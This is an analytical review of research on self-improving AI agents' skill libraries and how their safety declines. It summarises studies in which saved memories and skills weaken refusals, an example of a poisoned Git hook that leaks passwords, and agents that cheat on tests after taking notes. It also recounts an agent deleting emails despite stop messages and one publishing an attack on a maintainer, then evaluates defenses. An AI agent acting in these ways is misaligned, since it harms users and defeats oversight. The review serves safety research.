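Version 7 still handled many more positions than the starting program, but it lost every game to an opponent that the starting program had always beaten. The score that guided the search rose from 150.4 for version 1 to 312.6 for version 7, so anyone watching only that score would have concluded that the system was getting steadily better. This result comes from one board game, so it shows that such a decline can happen but not how common it is.

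### What separates success from failure

The libraries that helped were built using evidence from outside the model. PILOT's experimenters used test programs to decide which skills to keep. In *SimSkill*, running the simulator could show that the agent was wrong. The agent made three versions of the claim that the simulator couldn't model a shared fleet of bicycles, and each time its critic found a way to do what the agent had called impossible. The agent saved a corrected account of what the simulator can do and did not save any skill based on the mistake.

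Rewriting without feedback offers no such correction. Byrnes predicted that errors would compound if models cut off from the outside world kept whatever seemed right to them, and thirty rounds of blind rewriting resemble that situation on a small scale. These studies used different tasks and models, so they don't isolate the effect of feedback, but the pattern is consistent enough that I expect an agent with no outside check to damage its library eventually.

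Feedback also has to show what the agent is losing. The Gomoku player had a score to guide it, and the customer-service workflow changed in response to real failures, but neither signal showed these losses. A gate that also reran tasks the agent could already do would have caught both declines, if it included the right tasks and opponents. It would also have to test the whole agent, because Voyager's skills worked separately and failed only when its script combined them.

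Libraries also need pruning and repair. *Selm* (2026) follows a small model working on spreadsheets. Adding five skills to its first five left accuracy at 17.5%. In the next round, the system added two skills and marked down four that had received bad feedback, and accuracy rose to 30.0%. Because both changes happened together, it isn't clear how much the pruning contributed. SimSkill's agent reused an old skill in a new task and only then found that the skill's map-downloading script failed on places with negative longitudes. A maintenance check found two other scripts that inflated a count by adding up its running total at every step.

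Such problems extend beyond these few systems. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, by Hao Wu and colleagues, identifies feedback quality, interactions between updates and independent validation as central constraints on the whole field.

### The experiment that would show sustained growth

None of these results shows an agent getting better and better because it builds on its own earlier methods. A test of successive library snapshots could show it:

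1. Give an agent a long series of varied tasks, say 2,000, and have it write all its own methods with one unchanged backbone model.
2. Save a copy of the library after every 200 tasks.
3. Run each copy on tasks the agent has never seen, some harder than any in the series and some like the earliest ones, without letting it learn from them.
4. Run the same agent on those tasks with an empty library and the same computing budget.
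5. Remove the early methods from the late copies and run the tasks again.

Sustained growth would mean that scores on the harder tasks keep rising from one copy to the next, scores on the early kind of task don't fall, and the agent with a library pulls further ahead of the one without. The fifth step tests whether the methods build on each other. If late methods work just as well without the early ones, they don't build on them, though they may still be useful.

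The test sets would have to be large. If two copies of the library give different results on a fifth of the tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 7 percentage points with 40 tasks and 1.4 with 1,000. Researchers would also have to repeat the whole series several times, because one lucky early discovery could affect everything after it.

Parts of this experiment already exist. *SkillFlow* (2026) presents a benchmark that tests agents as they accumulate and revise skills across a series of tasks. According to the paper, *SkillsBench* and four other benchmarks do not test this. Ban and colleagues describe EvoPathBench, which freezes an agent at successive points and tests it on new tasks with and without what it has saved. They also cite a 2026 study by Linfang Shang and colleagues in which the pass rate rose and then fell as a library grew. Guo and colleagues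 cite a four-round experiment in which an agent revised its skills after using them, and its performance also rose and then fell.

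## Does safety decline as methods accumulate?

Agents often become less safe once they start reusing what they have learned, even when the learning makes them better at their work. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 show this, including some in which nobody was trying to corrupt the agent. There is weaker evidence that safety keeps falling as an agent's library of methods grows. Much of the decline came early or from a few bad lessons, and its size depended on what the agents had learned from and how researchers tested them.

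### Four routes to misevolution

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) introduced the word "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve* for self-directed change that makes an agent harmful in ways nobody intended. They looked for it in an agent's memory, tools, workflow and weights.

To test memory, the researchers used SE-Agent, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B. It worked through 50 ordinary software problems from SWE-bench three times and saved the strategies that helped. The share it solved rose from 46% to 60%. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious code, such as viruses and ransomware. It refused 99.4% of them without the saved strategies and 54.4% with them, while successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining quarter of its answers with the strategies were neither refusals nor successful attacks.

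The two tests differed in more than memory, though, because the second prompt also included an instruction to use past strategies to help complete the current task. The study included no test of that prompt with an empty memory, which would have shown how much of the drop came from the wording.

In another experiment, a simulated customer-service agent held 100 conversations and saved its actions along with the customers' ratings. The researchers gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then began to favor refunds whatever the customer had asked for.

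A single lesson can therefore do a lot of damage. If each lesson an agent saves has a 1% chance of being this harmful, and the chances are independent, then after 100 lessons the chance of having saved at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

One simulation with ten test requests is too little data to estimate the real chance. The rating prompt in the paper's appendix is also odd, because it describes a salesperson and gives high marks only for lying about a product. If the refund simulation used similar scoring, its feedback strongly favored bad behavior.

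Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 sets of memories by hand, in which the action with the best past ratings was wrong for the current request. In one of three runs, GPT-5 took a harmful action in 14 of the 40 cases, the fewest of any model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 39, the most. No model took a harmful action without the memories. In one case, an agent told a user with a gunshot wound to try deep breathing. This is good evidence that models act on misleading memories, but it doesn't show how often agents form such memories by themselves.

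In the tool experiment, eight models attempted 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, for example one that unpacks an archive. The second was similar but riskier, such as unpacking an archive built to overwrite files outside its folder. On average, the agents handled 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely. The 76% in the paper's introduction is the result for the worst model, GPT-4o. The saved tool was flawed in 34.5% of all cases, and in another 31.0% the agent used a sound tool carelessly.

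The experiment shows that an agent can save a tool with a security flaw and use it again. It doesn't measure a decline in safety, because the researchers didn't test how safely the same models would do the second task without a saved tool. Language models often write insecure code even without one.

The program AFlow spent 20 rounds improving an agent's workflow, the steps it followed on programming problems. The agent then refused 5.6% of malicious requests, down from 36.3%, and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The improved workflow looked harmless, since it wrote three answers and chose one. In the example the researchers examined, it chose working malicious code over a version that only printed messages.

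Some of this drop could come from simple arithmetic. Suppose each answer has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, independently of the others, and the workflow refuses only if all three answers do. It would then refuse

$$0.363^3 \approx 4.8\%$$

of the time, close to the measured 5.6%. Three answers to the same request aren't really independent, so the close match may be a coincidence. But extra attempts can clearly wear down refusals even if the agent has learned nothing harmful.

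The last way safety can decline is through changes to the model's weights. In a method called Absolute Zero, a model invents coding problems and trains itself by solving them. All four models trained this way became less safe, and one model's refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 31.3% to 0.6%. The researchers found nothing harmful in the training problems they examined. When they tracked two models over 200 training steps, safety fell gradually, whereas the refund agent changed suddenly.

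Simple fixes recovered part of what the agents had lost:

| What changed | Measure | Before learning | After learning | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Weights | Safe answers | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |

The memory fix was an instruction to treat memories as references, not rules, and it didn't reduce the share of software problems the agent solved. The workflow fix was an instruction to avoid harmful answers when choosing among the three. The fix for the weights was further training on 1,000 safety examples.

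A warning helped more when agents turned downloaded projects into tools. Without the warning, Qwen3-235B refused 7.3% of projects with hidden malicious code, compared with 69.0% when it was told to check whether each project was safe. For tools that agents write themselves, Shao and colleagues suggest scanning each tool before saving it and having a model check it again each time the agent reuses it, but they didn't test this.

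### Why harmless experience can weaken refusals

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled test of memory. The agents learned only from harmless web or household tasks, and the underlying models' weights never changed. For each new task, the agent received the three most relevant items from its memory. The researchers then asked it to do something harmful.

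With each of the seven models, agents carried out harmful requests more often after learning, on all three safety benchmarks. On BrowserART, a test for agents that use a web browser, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. These agents learned from a fixed set of past tasks. When the GPT-4o agent learned continuously instead, its rate reached 51%.

A longer prompt can also change a model's behavior, so the team replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate was then 38%, almost the same as before learning. The other models showed a similar pattern, so the content of the memories probably caused most of the increase.

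The researchers then read cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Some memories described an action that was harmless in its original setting but dangerous in the new one, such as lighting something in a house. Others described general routines for getting a task done. Because the memories came from successful work, they contained much more advice about how to proceed than about when to stop.

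In a smaller group of cases, the memory had only corrected the format of the agent's commands, which let the agent complete a harmful task it had apparently been failing. These made up none of the examined cases for one model on BrowserART but 39% of those for Claude 4.5 Sonnet on the household test. Part of the measured decline in safety therefore comes from the agent becoming more competent, and a developer couldn't remove that part just by teaching the agent to refuse.

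The results on accumulation are mixed. Giving the agent more memories at once made it less safe, even though each one was harmless. As the agents kept learning, harmful behavior rose quickly, leveled off and never returned to its starting level. The leveling off makes sense if the agent sees only three memories at a time, however many it has stored. But Zhao and colleagues saw safety decline further in a longer run of more than 800 steps.

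In another experiment, agents learned from a mixture of harmless and harmful tasks. Records of completed harmful tasks made their later behavior worse. Records of refusals largely prevented this decline, but the agents then completed fewer legitimate tasks.

### A harmful method that outlives its task

An attacker may try to get an agent to save something harmful. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a Git hook, a script that runs automatically when a programmer uses the version-control program Git. The hook would send local settings files, which often contain passwords, to an outside address, and the user asks the agent to save this as the standard convention. Much later, someone asks for the standard hooks on a new copy of the project, and the agent installs the script that leaks the files.

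The researchers call this skill misevolution and divide it into three gates. Unlike the gates in earlier sections, these are stages that the harm has to pass through:

1. **Authoring:** the agent saves an unsafe procedure in a skill.
2. **Retrieval:** the agent loads that skill for a later task.
3. **Execution:** the agent follows the skill and causes harm.

The study tested the agents Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw, all running on the model MiniMax-M2.7. Five learning methods ran on every agent, and Hermes's built-in method ran only on Hermes, making 21 pairings of method and agent. The 525 tasks formed 25 series of 21. In each series, three blocks of three malicious tasks alternated with three blocks of three related harmless tasks, and three new harmless tasks followed in a fresh session. Every task started with a new conversation and a clean computer environment, so only the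 skill library carried over from one task to the next.

According to an AI judge, all 21 pairings wrote unsafe skills, 19 loaded them in the fresh session and 15 caused harm there. A second judge, from a different company, counted 14 pairings that caused harm, and it agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on about 94% of 450 sampled runs.

Learning made the agent complete malicious tasks more often in 17 pairings. It also improved the completion of harmless tasks in 15 pairings, so a developer looking only at performance would probably have missed the problem.

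A skill can be unsafe without causing harm every time. When OpenClaw used the learning method AutoSkill, the judge rated 43% of the saved skills unsafe. The agent loaded an unsafe skill on 45% of the fresh tasks and caused harm on 15%. With another method, SkillOpt, OpenClaw wrote very broad unsafe skills but never loaded them in the fresh session. The records of these stages are imperfect. With EvoSkill, OpenClaw loaded skills rated unsafe on 25% of the fresh tasks but caused harm on 28%, so some of the harm didn't come through a recorded unsafe skill.

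Some of the learning methods were designed in ways that favored saving harmful procedures. SkillsVote learns from successful tasks, and this benchmark counted a malicious task as successful if the agent did what the attacker wanted. EvoSkill learns from failures, so it treated a refusal as a problem to fix. Every agent using EvoSkill caused harm on 25% to 31% of the fresh tasks. A developer could avoid much of this by not counting obedience to a harmful request as success, provided the system can recognize the request as harmful.

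The team also varied the number of malicious tasks in two pairings, Claude Code with AutoSkill and Hermes with its built-in method. Harm in the fresh session averaged 16.0% with no malicious tasks, 35.3% after one block of three, 34.0% after six tasks and 41.3% after nine. Most of the increase came with the first block, and going from three tasks to nine added only six points.

When the malicious tasks came early in a series, the agents caused harm on 40.7% of the harmless tasks during learning, compared with 19.8% when they came late, because a bad skill learned early has more later tasks to affect. Harm in the fresh session was similar either way.

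Mao and colleagues built the benchmark from patterns that an automated search had already found to produce unsafe skills or harmful reuse, so these rates aren't estimates for ordinary use. Their defense, SafeEvolve, checks skills when the agent writes them and again when it retrieves them, and greatly reduced the harm.

Deliberate attacks on the library have a similar effect. According to *EvoSkill Injection* (2026), planting malicious skills raised the share of harmful responses from 6.5% to 19.2% for AutoSkill. For ExpeL, another agent that learns from experience, harmful responses rose from 8.8% to 15.2% and explicit refusals from 16.2% to 51.0%. A corrupted library can therefore make an agent both more harmful and less useful.

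### Does the decline need an attacker?

Shao and colleagues found that safety declined with no attacker involved in the learning. But when Mao and colleagues replaced all the malicious tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the fresh session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. They conclude that the malicious tasks caused the harm. If so, a company that kept attackers away from its agents might have little to worry about.

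The two studies tested different things, though. The 2025 study's memory and workflow tests gave agents harmful requests after they had learned from ordinary work. In the control experiment by Mao and colleagues, agents learned from ordinary work and then did only more of it, so the experiment couldn't show whether they had become more willing to carry out harmful requests.

| What the agent learned from | Later ordinary tasks | Later harmful requests |
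|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work only | Mao and colleagues: harm on 1.5% of tasks | Shao and colleagues: refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4%; Zhao and colleagues: more harmful requests carried out with all seven models |
| Ordinary and malicious work | Mao and colleagues: harm on 13.1% of tasks | Mao and colleagues: more harmful tasks completed in 17 of 21 pairings |

The results are compatible because ordinary experience can make an agent easier to misuse without making it harmful to people who give it ordinary work. In 15 of the 21 pairings in the control experiment, the agent still saved at least one skill that the judge rated unsafe, but these skills rarely caused harm on the final tasks.

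The choice of model also affects how much decline a study can detect. Qwen3-Coder initially refused almost every malicious request, so its refusal rate could fall a long way. MiniMax-M2.7 completed between 44% and 65% of the malicious tasks before it had learned any methods, depending on the agent software. A study of that model can show harmful methods spreading, but it can't show as large a drop in refusals.

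The 16% harm rate with no malicious tasks is far above the 1.5% figure, but a learned method probably wasn't responsible, because the judge had no saved skills to score at that point. The 16% is an average across two systems. Claude Code with AutoSkill had 5 harmful outcomes in 75 tasks, and Hermes with its built-in method had 19 in 75. Rates were also higher throughout this experiment than in the main one. After nine malicious tasks, Claude Code with AutoSkill caused harm on 34.7% of the fresh tasks, compared with 16.0% in the main experiment.

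Comparing the 16% with the 1.5% would therefore be a mistake. Within the two pairings, nine malicious tasks raised the harm rate by about 25 points, which still supports the main finding. The high starting rate is strange, because the researchers had checked that an agent without a library handled these tasks safely, and the paper doesn't explain it. I suspect the results vary a lot from run to run.

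### Harmless lessons in the wrong place

The low rate of harm after ordinary work also depends on what the agent learns from it. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), agents did small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it in one of six ways to stop asking. The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions.

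In a fresh session, the agent received a high-stakes task, such as a change to a payment, with a problem it could have caught by asking or checking. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in less than 1% of runs. With their own notes, Sonnet acted unsafely in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the set of tasks. The notes came from coding chores, but they increased unsafe behavior about as much on everyday tasks as on coding tasks.

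One cause was that the agents wrote down more than the user had said. A request to skip a confirmation became a rule never to ask for one, and a review rated 93% of 599 notes broader than the original instruction. Let $c_0$ be the situation in which acting without asking was appropriate, and $x$ the situation the agent is in now. If checking first is the safe choice everywhere else, an agent that follows a note with no conditions does harm with probability

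$$P(x \neq c_0).$$

If only 20% of the agent's later tasks resemble the original task, it will act wrongly on the other 80%, even though the note was right when the agent wrote it.

Agents still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of runs when they received the full original conversation instead of a note, so an accurate record doesn't remove the problem. A reviewer who reads only the notes may also miss the danger, because ratings of the notes' breadth didn't consistently predict what the agents did.

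Other harmless habits spread in the same way. In one experiment, agents correctly updated outdated software tests in ten sessions and kept notes on how to do it. They then worked on problems whose tests could be passed only by violating the specification. Opus 4.8 cheated on 74% of them with its notes and 29% without, while the newer Fable 5's rate barely changed. In another experiment, users said they had been hurt by feedback that was too gentle. After writing notes about this, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

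Mao and colleagues used harmless tasks to teach ordinary procedures, then tested agents on final tasks that a clean agent could do safely. Liang and colleagues deliberately taught a habit that fits one situation and tested it where it doesn't fit. They also loaded the note automatically every time. The rates they report are therefore much higher than a typical user should expect, but a user could easily give an agent such a permission, and no filter for malicious content would catch it.

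### Two incidents with OpenClaw

Reports from people directly involved in incidents can show failures that benchmarks leave out, but not how common those failures are. The deleted-email incident that Sheth and colleagues cite happened to Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta and described it publicly in February 2026. Yue had told an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for approval. This had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its conversation to make room, and it dropped the instruction to wait. It began deleting emails and kept going despite messages telling it to stop, so Yue had to run to the computer to end it.

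Here the agent became unsafe because it had not saved the approval rule in its long-term memory. It saved the rule afterward. A library can make an agent safer if it preserves the right lessons, which is easy to overlook when most of the experiments are designed to find harmful ones.

The other incident involved an agent that could rewrite its own instructions. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python plotting library Matplotlib, reported that an OpenClaw agent had published a blog post attacking him after he rejected its code. The agent's anonymous operator later released the file that defined its personality, which included an instruction not to stand down. The operator couldn't say which version of the model had added or changed some of the lines.

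Without a record of the edits, we can't tell whether the agent made itself more combative or the operator had mostly written it that way. The case is weak evidence of misevolution, but a good reason to record where every change came from.

### An experiment that could settle more of this

Liang and colleagues come closest to a deciding experiment, because they gave the same models the same later tasks with and without memory. But they mostly tested single notes. A study of accumulation would need to keep the model, the agent software, the prompt wording, the later tasks and the judge the same, and change only the agent's past experience. It could compare five groups:

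- agents with an empty library
- agents with unrelated text of the same length as the retrieved methods
- agents that learned from ordinary work
- agents that learned from ordinary work that included a few narrow permissions
- agents that learned from the same work with a small, known share of malicious tasks

As in the proposed test of sustained growth, researchers would test saved copies of each library. These copies could hold 10, 100 and 1,000 methods, for example. The agent should load the same number of methods from each copy, because a larger library might otherwise also mean a longer prompt. With each copy, the agent would receive ordinary tasks, harmful requests and tasks with a hidden danger that a careful agent would check for.

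The study would also have to separate the agent's willingness to carry out harmful requests from its ability to do so. For each harmful request, researchers could write a harmless version that takes the same steps, such as deleting a folder of test files instead of a customer's records. If the agent's success rate rises equally on both versions, it has probably become more capable. If the rate rises only on the harmful version, its refusals have weakened. The study needs this comparison because, as *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues, evidence that an agent reuses its methods successfully isn't evidence that the reuse is safe.

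Detecting rare harms would require a large experiment. Researchers would need about 1,500 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the harm rate from 1.5% to 3%, whereas each pairing in *Practice Makes Unsafe* had 75 in the fresh session. They would also have to repeat the learning process many times, because one bad skill can affect every task that shares its library. The repeats would show how often an agent makes a mistake like the refund rule on its own.

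## Can a growing library be checked and bounded without losing its use?

In tests, developers have prevented most of the harm from a growing library, and some of their defenses left the agent just as useful. But checking skills one at a time misses what several can do together, and reading a skill doesn't always show what will happen when an agent follows it. Limits enforced outside the model are more dependable because they can work even when nobody has noticed a bad skill.

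The Git skill from the earlier example installs a project's standard hooks but also sends local settings files to an outside address. Developers have several chances to catch it.

### When the agent writes the skill

In SafeEvolve, the defense Mao and colleagues built, a model called the critic reads the new skill together with its lineage, gives the skill a risk score from 0 to 1, and marks any passages that look unsafe. A second model, the deleter, can cut those passages or narrow a rule that is too general, but it can't add anything. In the Git skill, it would ideally cut the step that sends the files and leave the rest. The critic then scores the edited skill, and SafeEvolve uses it only if it still loads and its risk score is lower than the original's.

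An editor that can only cut is less likely to introduce new mistakes, but it can't fix a skill that lacks a necessary step. If a skill deletes old backups without checking that a newer one exists, the editor can't add the check. After two failed attempts to repair a skill, SafeEvolve saves the original anyway and attaches the critic's findings to its lineage. In tests on OpenClaw, 18.8% of the saved skills were still unsafe, compared with 37.4% without SafeEvolve.

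Other checks at this stage protect what a skill already does well. The system in *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (2026) uses a reviewer model to compare the old and new versions, and rejects updates that drop or weaken useful rules without good reason. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) describes Memento-Skills, which runs automatic tests on a rewritten skill and can return to the old version. Both could help prevent the losses that Guo and colleagues found when models rewrote skills without feedback. Neither is mainly a safety check, though, and a reviewer might keep the step that sends the files because it looks like part of a working procedure.

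### Before the agent uses the skill

A developer can also run the skill in a simulated environment and watch what it does. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSentry*, describe a system that does this in five steps:

1. It lists the files, operations and destinations that the skill's advertised task requires. This list is the capability contract, and a skill can't widen it by asking for more access.
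2. It reads the skill for behavior that might go beyond the contract and plans a test for each case.
3. It builds two simulated environments that differ only in a decoy, such as a fake password file that the task doesn't need.
4. It runs the task in each environment, once with the skill and once without.
5. It reports a violation if the agent completed an action outside the contract, did so only with the skill, and the skill's contents explain why.

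The runs without the skill are necessary because an agent might take the same action on its own. One skill was described as asking before it deleted temporary files, and a scanner that only read the skill accepted that description. SkillSentry put decoy files in the folder and ran the task without confirming the deletion. The files were deleted only when the skill was on.

On the SkillTrustBench benchmark, SkillSentry caught 96.1% of harmful skills and wrongly flagged 4.2% of harmless ones. A Cisco scanner that has a language model review each skill caught 97.0% but wrongly flagged 53.7%. SkillSentry both reads skills and runs them, and it did worse with only one of these steps. When it ran skills without first reading them for suspicious behavior, it caught only 8% of the harmful ones, because ordinary tasks seldom trigger hidden behavior. When it only read them, it caught 80% and wrongly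 flagged 12% of the harmless ones. The scores for these partial versions are mostly multiples of 4%, so the samples were probably small.

SkillSentry's full procedure takes about two minutes and 195,000 tokens per skill, roughly 50 times as many tokens as a scanner that has a model read the skill once. If SkillSentry can't trigger the behavior it is testing for, it reports the skill as unresolved instead of safe.

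SkillSentry may be less effective on skills that agents write themselves. Li and colleagues tested skills from outside sources, many of which hid what they did. The Git skill's description might openly say that it copies settings to the team's address, which would make sending the files part of its advertised task. But the contract also reflects the company's policy, so SkillSentry could still catch the skill if that policy forbids sending such files.

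### While the agent uses the skill

SafeEvolve keeps collecting evidence about a skill after saving it. When a task ends in harm, it adds one to the harm count of every skill the agent loaded for that task. It retires a skill after two harmful uses, or sooner if the skill's risk score reaches 0.6.

This works only after a skill has caused harm and something has recognized it. A skill that causes harm once in every 100 uses would take 200 uses on average to reach a count of two. Because AutoSkill can load five skills at once, two bad tasks could also retire four harmless skills along with the harmful one.

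Mao and colleagues compared SafeEvolve with four other defenses on OpenClaw, using AutoSkill and EvoSkill. SecureClaw hardens the agent's setup with fixed rules. ClawKeeper adds safety skills, software plugins and a separate watcher. The "utility-only" version does the same kind of housekeeping as SafeEvolve but looks only at whether skills help with ordinary work. SafeEvolve-UP is a gentler version that tests each repair on a few ordinary tasks and puts doubtful skills in a reversible quarantine before retiring them. These are the results on 150 ordinary tasks in fresh sessions, 75 with each learning method:

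| Defense | Tasks that loaded an unsafe skill | Tasks with harm | Harmful tasks: AutoSkill + EvoSkill | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 11 + 21 | 53.3% |
| Utility-only | 30.7% | 8.0% | 12 + 0 | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw | 24.7% | 4.7% | 7 + 0 | 60.0% |
| ClawKeeper | 25.3% | 7.3% | 11 + 0 | 59.3% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 5 + 1 | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 6 + 2 | 52.0% |

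SafeEvolve had the least harm, but it lowered the agent's task completion rate by 12.7 points compared with no defense. SafeEvolve-UP lowered it by only 1.3 points. The harm rates for SafeEvolve, SecureClaw and SafeEvolve-UP come from six, seven and eight tasks respectively, so the order could easily change in another run. The agent completed 90 tasks with SecureClaw and 61 with SafeEvolve, a much larger difference. On these results, SecureClaw is a better choice than SafeEvolve.

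With SecureClaw, however, the agent loaded an unsafe skill on 37 of the 150 tasks, compared with 13 for SafeEvolve. If someone copied the library built with SecureClaw to an agent without its rules, those skills might do more harm.

The most surprising result came from the utility-only version, which greatly reduced harm and completed the most tasks without any information about safety. The whole reduction came with EvoSkill, where completed tasks also rose from 40% to 64%, so the harmful skills there were probably bad at ordinary work too. With AutoSkill, housekeeping didn't reduce harm at all. Some unsafe skills are useful, and a developer can't find those by looking for skills that perform badly.

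Retirement seems to account for much of the drop in completed tasks under SafeEvolve. Without it, the agent completed 91 tasks instead of 61, and harm rose from six tasks to eight. Retirement worked as designed, since the agent never again loaded any of the 169 skills that had reached two harmful uses. But preventing harm in two tasks is worth losing 30 completed ones only if the harm is serious.

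None of the defenses did much to stop the agent from completing malicious requests during learning. It completed 66% to 69% of them with a defense, compared with 70% without one.

### When the skill goes out of date

A skill can stop working when something outside it changes, as the restart command did in the earlier website example. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillGuard, which looks for such changes before the agent runs into them. SkillGuard lists the outside things a skill mentions, such as web addresses and software versions, then uses a model to identify those the skill depends on. For example, a skill depends on a version number in an installation command but not on the same number in a comment.

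A monitor that checks every address and version, regardless of what each is for, raised false alarms in 40% of cases. SkillGuard raised none in 599 cases where nothing important had changed. When given a list of real changes to look for, it found 76% of them with the best of five models but only 24% with the worst. In a live test on 49 real skills, it flagged 12 of the 22 that had gone out of date. It also flagged two that the researchers had first classed as current but later reclassified as out of date.

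Identifying which assumption failed also helps with repairs. A model fixed 78% of outdated skills in one round when given this information, and 10% when told only that the skill was out of date. With a plain description of the change, it fixed 60%, which isn't significantly different from 78% in this sample. The model failed on all three skills where a login method had changed.

SkillGuard finds outdated skills, not dangerous ones, so it could pass the Git skill as long as the outside address kept working. To detect changes in the agent's behavior, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends rerunning a fixed set of tasks and reviewing recently added skills if performance on any kind of task gets worse.

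### When someone removes old instructions

As models improve, they no longer need some of the instructions in older skills. A natural way to prune a skill is to delete each instruction and restore it only if the agent does worse on its test tasks. Zhan, Ma and Haddadi (2026), in *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents*, tried this with four models and 12 skills for controlling things like door locks, cameras and heaters. The procedure removed about 95% to 98% of the instructions and left 31 of the 48 pruned skills empty, yet the agents did their permitted tasks about as well as before.

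The researchers then made requests that differed from permitted ones in a single fact, such as asking for a living-room camera stream when one resident had not agreed to it. The agents carried out 38 of 432 such requests with the full skills. With the pruned skills they carried out 265, including at least one for each of the 12 skills.

The tests could not have shown this problem, because every test request was permitted. A skill with a rule to refuse requests that aren't permitted can give exactly the same results on such tests as a skill without the rule, so the rule looks useless. Developers can avoid this by adding test requests that the agent should refuse.

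The system in *Skill-V* (2026) avoids the danger by never deleting a skill. When a skill causes trouble, the system narrows the conditions under which the agent may use it. But it keeps even fundamentally flawed skills under tight restrictions, so the library fills up with methods the agent can hardly ever use. According to the paper, removing them will need a separate mechanism.

### Skills that do harm together

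Even if every skill in a library of 100 passes its own test, there are still 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three to test. If each combination took as long to test as one skill takes in SkillSentry, a single computer would take about a week to test the pairs and more than seven months to test the groups of three. Adding one more skill would create 100 new pairs and 4,950 new groups of three.

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how often two skills that each pass a safety check are risky together, using 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry. They recorded which of eight abilities each skill had, such as reading files or sending data over the internet, and listed ten combinations of abilities that no skill should have. When checked individually, 651 skills had none of these combinations. Of the 211,575 possible pairs of those 651 skills, 22% had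 a forbidden combination when the two skills' abilities were taken together.

Most of the flagged combinations were false alarms. A person reviewed 200 of them with help from two models, and the researchers estimate from this sample that about 18% of the flagged combinations were real risks. That would make roughly 4% of all the pairs risky, though this figure depends on an extra assumption about how the risks overlap.

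A risky pair of skills doesn't always lead to harm. When the researchers gave several models the same harmful request, Claude Haiku 4.5 carried it out in all nine trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in all nine. In another test, six models from other companies agreed to the request in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed, but in only 11 of 18 with a risky pair. The installed skills determine what an agent can do, but what it actually does depends mostly on the model and the request.

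The risk of combining skills also depends on the task. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) treats the path an agent takes through several skills as the basic unit of risk. Two skills that are unrelated in one task may interact in another, for example when the first produces a list of files that the second puts into a report. The risk of a path is the chance that the agent takes it multiplied by the chance that it then leads to harm. If an agent takes a path in 2% of its tasks and the path leads to harm 5% of the time, it will cause harm in one task in 1,000.

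Adding up the abilities of all the installed skills and looking for forbidden combinations in the total takes much less computation. Wang and colleagues built a checker that does this in less than a millisecond, but a growing library will soon fail it. In their sample, 46% of the skills could read files and 71% could send data, so ten skills chosen at random would have a 99.8% chance of including both abilities. For a large library, limiting which skills an agent can combine on a particular task makes more sense. Even then, some jobs need a risky combination. Emailing a report, for example, requires an agent to read the file and send it.

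### Limits on the whole system

Instead of judging each skill, a developer can limit what the agent or its library can do:

| Limit | What it stops | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Damage outside the isolated environment | Work that needs outside access |
| Fixed permissions | Forbidden actions, whatever the skills contain | Legitimate actions that the rules don't allow for |
| Cap on library size | Clutter and a growing number of combinations | Skills that are useful but rare |
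| Cap on rate of change | Large changes between reviews | Slower learning |
| Human approval | Bad skills that the reviewer recognizes | The reviewer's time, and delay |
| Rollback | Further use of a bad change | Good lessons learned since then |

The best evidence is for fixed permissions. In another part of their experiment, Zhan and colleagues had ordinary software check each action the model requested, before it reached the device, against the rules and the current facts, such as which residents had agreed to the camera. The agents used the same pruned skills as before, but forbidden actions fell from 265 to zero. Putting the same rules in the prompt instead left 29 forbidden actions.

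One model, GPT-5.6-sol, completed fewer permitted tasks under the check, finishing 27 of 36 compared with 34 with the full skill. It had mostly refused the other tasks itself, probably because the pruned skill no longer explained when they were allowed. The software hadn't blocked any of them. When the researchers added instructions about the model's responsibilities, it completed 31 tasks, still with no forbidden actions. A stricter check, which required every detail of a request to match the permission exactly, rejected eight permitted requests because the models had filled in an optional setting.

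These results come from simulated homes where the software always had correct information about who had agreed to what. A real check would fail if its information was wrong or if the agent had another way to reach the device.

Limiting an agent to approved tools does not guarantee that the skills it writes will stay within its original scope, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* claims that it does. Franco and Gershenson proved that an agent with an approved tool for running programs can run a dangerous program, and the ClawHub pairs show how two acceptable abilities can combine into a risk. Permissions that specify which data may go where are safer than a list of approved tools.

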